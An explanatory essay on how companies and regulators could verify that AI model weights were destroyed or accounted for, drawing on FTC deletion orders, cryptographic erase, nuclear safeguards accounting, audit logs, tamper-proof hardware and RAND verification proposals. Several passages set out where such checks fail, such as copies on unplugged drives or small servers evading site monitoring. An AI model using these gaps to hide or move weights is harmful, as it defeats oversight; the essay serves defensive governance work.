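Everalbum ran a photo storage app called Ever. The FTC alleged that the company used customers' photos to train facial recognition, and the terms of their settlement are in the FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order*. WW, formerly Weight Watchers, and its subsidiary Kurbo collected children's data through a weight-loss app. The pharmacy chain Rite Aid used facial recognition on its customers. In December 2023, it agreed to the FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024).

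| Order | What the company had to destroy | Deadline | Copies held by others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everalbum, 2021 | "models or algorithms developed in whole or in part using Biometric Information" from app users | 90 days | No duty to pursue them |
| WW and Kurbo, 2022 | "models or algorithms developed in whole or in part using Personal Information" from children | 90 days | No such duty among the reported terms |
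| Rite Aid, entered 2024 | Customer photos and videos, and "any data, models, or algorithms derived in whole or in part therefrom" | 45 days | Instruct recipients to delete them within 60 days, except government bodies |

These definitions depend on where a model came from, not how well it works. A model that used a single child's record is covered even if it is useless, while a model trained on lawful data is exempt even if it is as capable as a covered one. The company therefore doesn't have to set an equivalence threshold, but it does need good records of which data went into which model. It is also somewhat unclear whether the definitions cover a student model trained only on the outputs of a forbidden one. "Derived" in the Rite Aid order fits such a student better than "developed using" in the other two orders.

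Everalbum could keep material that another law or a court required it to keep, such as evidence in a lawsuit, but it had to describe the material, name the legal obligation, and confirm destruction within 30 days of that obligation ending. A developer could use the same rule for its own exceptions, because a copy that a lawyer holds as evidence is much less troubling if the developer has listed it.

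All three orders rely on a written statement, sworn under penalty of perjury, that the company has destroyed the material. In Everalbum's case, the FTC could also demand further sworn reports and records within ten days, interview willing staff, and pose as a customer. The order did not require an outside inspection of the company's systems. According to MediaPost's *Everalbum Finalizes FTC Settlement, Will Delete Facial-Recognition Algorithms*, the FTC promised to publish the company's one-year compliance report because of public interest in the deletion. Everalbum, by then renamed Paravision, answered the deletion clause with one sentence confirming that it had submitted the required statements on time. It did not explain how it had found and erased the models, or whether anyone had checked.

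The threat of a perjury charge discourages an executive from lying, but it doesn't help an honest one find a forgotten backup. Davis Wright Tremaine's *FTC COPPA Settlement Requires Deletion of Children's Personal Information* (2022) points out that in the WW case the FTC had not identified any affected model, or even alleged that Kurbo had trained one. A company could file the same statement in good faith whether it never had such a model, destroyed every copy or overlooked one.

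Rite Aid had to go further and identify every outside recipient of the material, send each one the complaint and the order, tell it what to delete and demand written confirmation. It then had to forward any replies to the FTC within ten days. The order generally could not oblige recipients to comply, and it didn't require them to trace copies they had passed on. Because the deletion instruction left out government bodies, a police department that had received photos or a model could keep them.

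Such copies can be many years old. In 2014 the dating site OkCupid gave nearly three million user photos to Clarifai, a facial recognition company whose investors included OkCupid's founders. The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* (2026) reports that Clarifai certified to the FTC in April 2026 that it had deleted the photos. Clarifai also told a congresswoman's office that it had deleted all models trained on them and had not shared the data. It did not say how long it had used the models. It is still unknown whether other companies have versions of the models, either through licences or as the basis for newer ones.

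The FTC's settlement with OkCupid, announced in March 2026, ordered no deletion. *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies* (Hughes and Whitford, 2026) quotes FTC commissioner Mark Meador, who said that people view deleting data and algorithms as one of "the more extreme measures", but that no option had been ruled out. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 also told the FTC to review its existing orders and seek changes to any that unduly burden AI innovation, as quoted in Holland & Knight's *A Look At The FTC's Current Approach To AI Regulation*. The FTC still orders companies to delete data, as Mealey's' *FTC Orders Education Tech Company To Strengthen Security After Student Data Breach* (2026) reports, but orders to destroy models may become rarer.

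### Destroying the key

A company that wants to delete a model has to erase many files. Overwriting a disk erases only what is on that disk, so if a model has forty backups in five buildings, someone has to find and overwrite all forty.

A quicker method is cryptographic erase, in which the owner encrypts the data from the start and later destroys the key. The second revision of SP 800-88, the guidance on erasing storage media from the US standards agency NIST, retains this technique (Chandramouli and Hibbard, 2025). It replaced the 2014 edition in September 2025. Its July 2025 draft, *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (NIST, 2025), defines erasure as making access to the data infeasible "for a given level of effort", so even a claim of deletion needs to specify a limit on effort.

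Destroying the key makes all encrypted copies unreadable at once, including those the developer has forgotten and those a thief has taken, because they all need the same key. The developer can therefore destroy a model without knowing how many encrypted copies exist. An attacker has no realistic chance of guessing the key. A 256-bit key has about 1.2 × 10⁷⁷ possible values, and trying a billion billion of them every second would take around 2 × 10⁵¹ years on average to find the right one.

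The owner does have to know whether every copy was encrypted and how many copies of the key there were. If one server left readable weights in a disk cache, the model survives the destruction of the key. NIST's 2014 edition warned against relying on the technique if the owner had turned on encryption only after storing sensitive data, since readable remnants might still be on the device. A spare key in an old backup of the key service is just as bad, because it can decrypt every encrypted copy that anyone has kept. Spare keys are also harder to find than terabytes of weights, because a key fits on a slip of paper.

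The new edition expands the types of key an owner can destroy for this purpose, refers to an international standard for wiping them, and clarifies when keys managed outside the storage device may be acceptable (NIST, 2025). The strength of the evidence also depends on where the key was made. If a hardware module generated the key and was built never to release it, wiping the module destroys the only copy, but if staff could export the key, a record of the wipe shows only that this module no longer holds it.

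### A promise to keep the weights

Some developers have reasons not to delete their models. In November 2025 Anthropic committed to preserving the weights of every model it has publicly released, and of models it uses significantly inside the company, for at least as long as the company exists. Its reasons included research on past models, some users' attachment to them, and the possibility that models have preferences or welfare of their own. Anthropic therefore can't claim that no copy of a retired Claude model remains, though it could claim that every remaining copy is in a listed place.

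Preserving a model for a long time takes several copies. If a single archive has a 1 per cent chance of being lost each year (an invented rate), it has only a 74 per cent chance of surviving for 30 years. With three archives that fail independently, the chance that at least one survives is about 98 per cent, and replacing lost copies would raise it further. But each archive is another place the model could be stolen from. The keys need backups too, since losing the only key would break a promise to preserve the model, just as losing the files would. The developer needs these spare keys to preserve the model, but has to account for all of them if it ever wants to erase the model.

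Secret sharing, an established cryptographic method, eases the conflict between preserving an archived model and being able to erase it. A developer can split the archive's encryption key into five shares so that any three rebuild it and any two reveal nothing about it. The archive then survives the loss of two shares, and the developer can erase the model by making sure that three are destroyed. This works only if nobody kept the complete key after an earlier rebuild.

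Anthropic's commitment could also conflict with a legal order to destroy a model. The constitution for Claude that the company published in January 2026 makes an exception for extreme cases such as a legal requirement, so an order like the one against Everalbum would presumably override the commitment. The commitment covers models that were released or significantly used, so it gives Anthropic no reason to keep hundreds of intermediate checkpoints. Deleting those would leave the company fewer files to guard indefinitely.

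### Why counting works for plutonium

Inspectors of nuclear plants have long had to check that nobody has removed material in secret. They divide a plant into areas and calculate a balance for each:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

If all measurements were perfect and nothing were missing, the result would be zero. The table gives an invented example in which a thief has taken one kilogram from a plutonium store. It then applies the same sum to a set of model files after a thief has copied one of them.

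| | Plutonium, in kilograms | Copies of a model |
|---|---|---|
| Opening stock | 100 | 4 |
| Receipts, or new copies made | 40 | 3 |
| Shipments, or copies deleted | 30 | 2 |
| Closing stock after the theft | 109 | 5 |
| Unaccounted for | 1 | 0 |

A stolen kilogram of plutonium shows up as a shortfall when the store's contents are compared with its accounts. Copying a model's file leaves the original in place and creates a copy that was never in the accounts, so the same comparison finds nothing missing.

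A count of model files can still uncover some mistakes. If inspectors found six copies instead of the recorded five, the balance would be minus one, and the developer would know that somebody had made a copy without recording it. But the count covers only the places that inspectors search. The entry for deleted copies may also be wrong if one of them survives in a snapshot.

Nuclear accounting has limits too. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly the amount from which someone might make a bomb. A plant that handles 8,000 kilograms a year and measures it to within 1 per cent could be wrong by 80 kilograms, ten times the IAEA's figure, so the IAEA also uses seals, cameras and inspections. An AI developer has to rely on similar measures without a material balance for them to supplement.

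### Correct and complete

The IAEA distinguishes between a correct declaration, in which everything listed is as described, and a complete one, which leaves nothing out. Inspectors can test correctness by visiting the listed places, but to test completeness they have to look for evidence of things the declaration omits.

In the best-known case, South Africa secretly built six nuclear weapons and began a seventh, then dismantled them before it joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991. It declared its nuclear material to the IAEA that year but did not reveal the weapons programme until March 1993. Inspectors could weigh the declared uranium to confirm that the list was correct, but they also had to work out whether the country had kept some back.

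IAEA inspectors checked South Africa's declaration partly by reconstructing the past output of its enrichment plant from operating records. Natural uranium contains about 0.71 per cent uranium-235, the form needed for a bomb. Enrichment concentrates uranium-235 but doesn't create any. For example, 10,000 kilograms of natural uranium contains about 71 kilograms of uranium-235. If the plant's waste contains 45 kilograms, its product can't contain more than about 26, and inspectors can compare that amount with the declaration. The IAEA found no indication that the declaration was incomplete, which is a more careful conclusion than that it was complete. It took until 2010 to reach the wider conclusion that all nuclear material in the country was in peaceful use.

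Part of this method does transfer to AI, because training uses up computing time. Suppose a developer has 10,000 chips that provide 7.2 million chip-hours in 30 days. If declared training runs account for 6.8 million and repairs and idle time for 0.3 million, 100,000 chip-hours are unexplained. The last stages of Olmo 3's training, from the end of pre-training onwards, took about 280,000 chip-hours. If the records are accurate, an inspector could therefore conclude that the unexplained time was too little for another run of that size.

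Such a balance helps to show that a list of *models* is complete, but it provides almost no evidence about copies of them. Copying the 2 TB of weights of a trillion-parameter model takes about half an hour at one gigabyte per second and doesn't require an accelerator. Small training jobs would also escape notice, such as the fine-tuning run described in *s1*, which took about seven chip-hours.

### Logs and hardware that refuses to export

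A developer has no inventory balance that would reveal an extra copy, but can try to record every event that could create one. If the readable weights are available only through a single service, and that service logs every request, any copy has to start with a logged request. The developer can then check what happened to the weights after each request. Each log entry can include a digital fingerprint of the entry before it, so that deleting an entry later would leave a mismatch.

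The chain protects existing entries but can't reveal a read that the service never recorded. An administrator may have copied the disk directly, or researchers may have copied the model before logging began. A serving machine also has a legitimate reason to read the weights, and the log doesn't show whether someone later copied them from its memory. Logs therefore support a claim of completeness only if they start with the first checkpoint and cover every machine that ever held readable weights. The register of devices in the EU's Code of Practice has a similar gap.

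Specialised hardware could close more of these gaps. One example is the tamper-proof weight module that Gekker and colleagues list as a priority. If such a module could run a model but never release its weights, and no readable copy had ever existed outside the modules, the developer could check for stolen copies by counting the modules. A stolen module would be missing from the count, whereas a file can be copied while the original stays in place. This check would be close to the balance used for plutonium, except that the developer would count modules instead of weighing material.

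This depends on the whole history of the model, because a checkpoint saved on an ordinary server during training would not be counted. A thief might also open a module, extract the weights and put the module back. For now, the module is a proposal. Gekker and colleagues also list better methods for auditing AI companies' security among their ten most important priorities, along with mathematical proofs that a system can't take certain dangerous actions, such as unauthorised exfiltration. None of these is yet a finished tool that an inspector could rely on.

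### Searches

Finding a hidden copy disproves the claim that none remains, but a search that finds nothing supports the claim only in proportion to how much it covers. Suppose an inspector thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a hidden copy exists, searches half of the places where it could be and would certainly find it there. If the search finds nothing, the chance that a copy exists falls only to 11 per cent, since 0.1 ÷ 0.9 = 0.11. Searching the same half again would not lower it further, so the inspector has to look in new places, such as outside storage companies and former employees' drives.

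A search can miss altered copies even in the places it covers, and a well-encrypted copy looks like random data. The network searches in RAND's SL2 rules are therefore useful for finding a careless researcher's file, but a search that finds nothing is much weaker evidence that nobody has deliberately hidden a copy.

### Monitoring sites and protecting whistleblowers

Governments that agreed to limit dangerous AI models would need to check one another's compliance without trusting company records. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Baker, Kulp and colleagues at RAND propose six largely independent ways to do this. One uses security features built into AI chips, two use monitoring devices attached to the chips, and three rely on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. If one method failed or a government tampered with it, another might still reveal a violation.

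Their proposal covers development and deployment that use thousands of advanced chips, and they warn that developers have yet to build or thoroughly test many of the technologies. A hidden copy can need far fewer chips. A 4-bit copy of a trillion-parameter model fits in the combined memory of one server with eight H100 chips, and a copy stored on an unplugged drive uses no advanced chips or electricity.

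*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025) sets a much lower limit. This draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that wants to halt the development of superintelligent AI, would move any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s into monitored facilities. That would make it very hard to train a leading model in secret, which is the draft's main aim. But the eight-chip server would still be under the limit, so its owner could run a stolen or undeclared model for a small number of users.

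Monitoring large sites therefore does more to limit what someone can do with a hidden copy than to find the copy. That may be enough for some threats. A country that kept a secret copy but had no unmonitored cluster would struggle to serve millions of people, run thousands of AI agents or start a much larger training run from the copy. But monitoring gives little protection against a single group asking the model for help with a weapon.

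Whistleblowers can report what no device has recorded, including copies made before monitoring began. Whistleblowing works better against an organised deception than against a lone thief. A company hiding a model from inspectors would need engineers to move the files, administrators to keep them out of the register and managers to approve the plan, and any of them could report it. An engineer who takes a copy home on a drive may be the only person who knows. A protected reporting channel must also accept reports of a colleague's undeclared copy even if it has not yet caused harm. Otherwise, the people most likely to know about the copy may be unable to report it until someone uses it.
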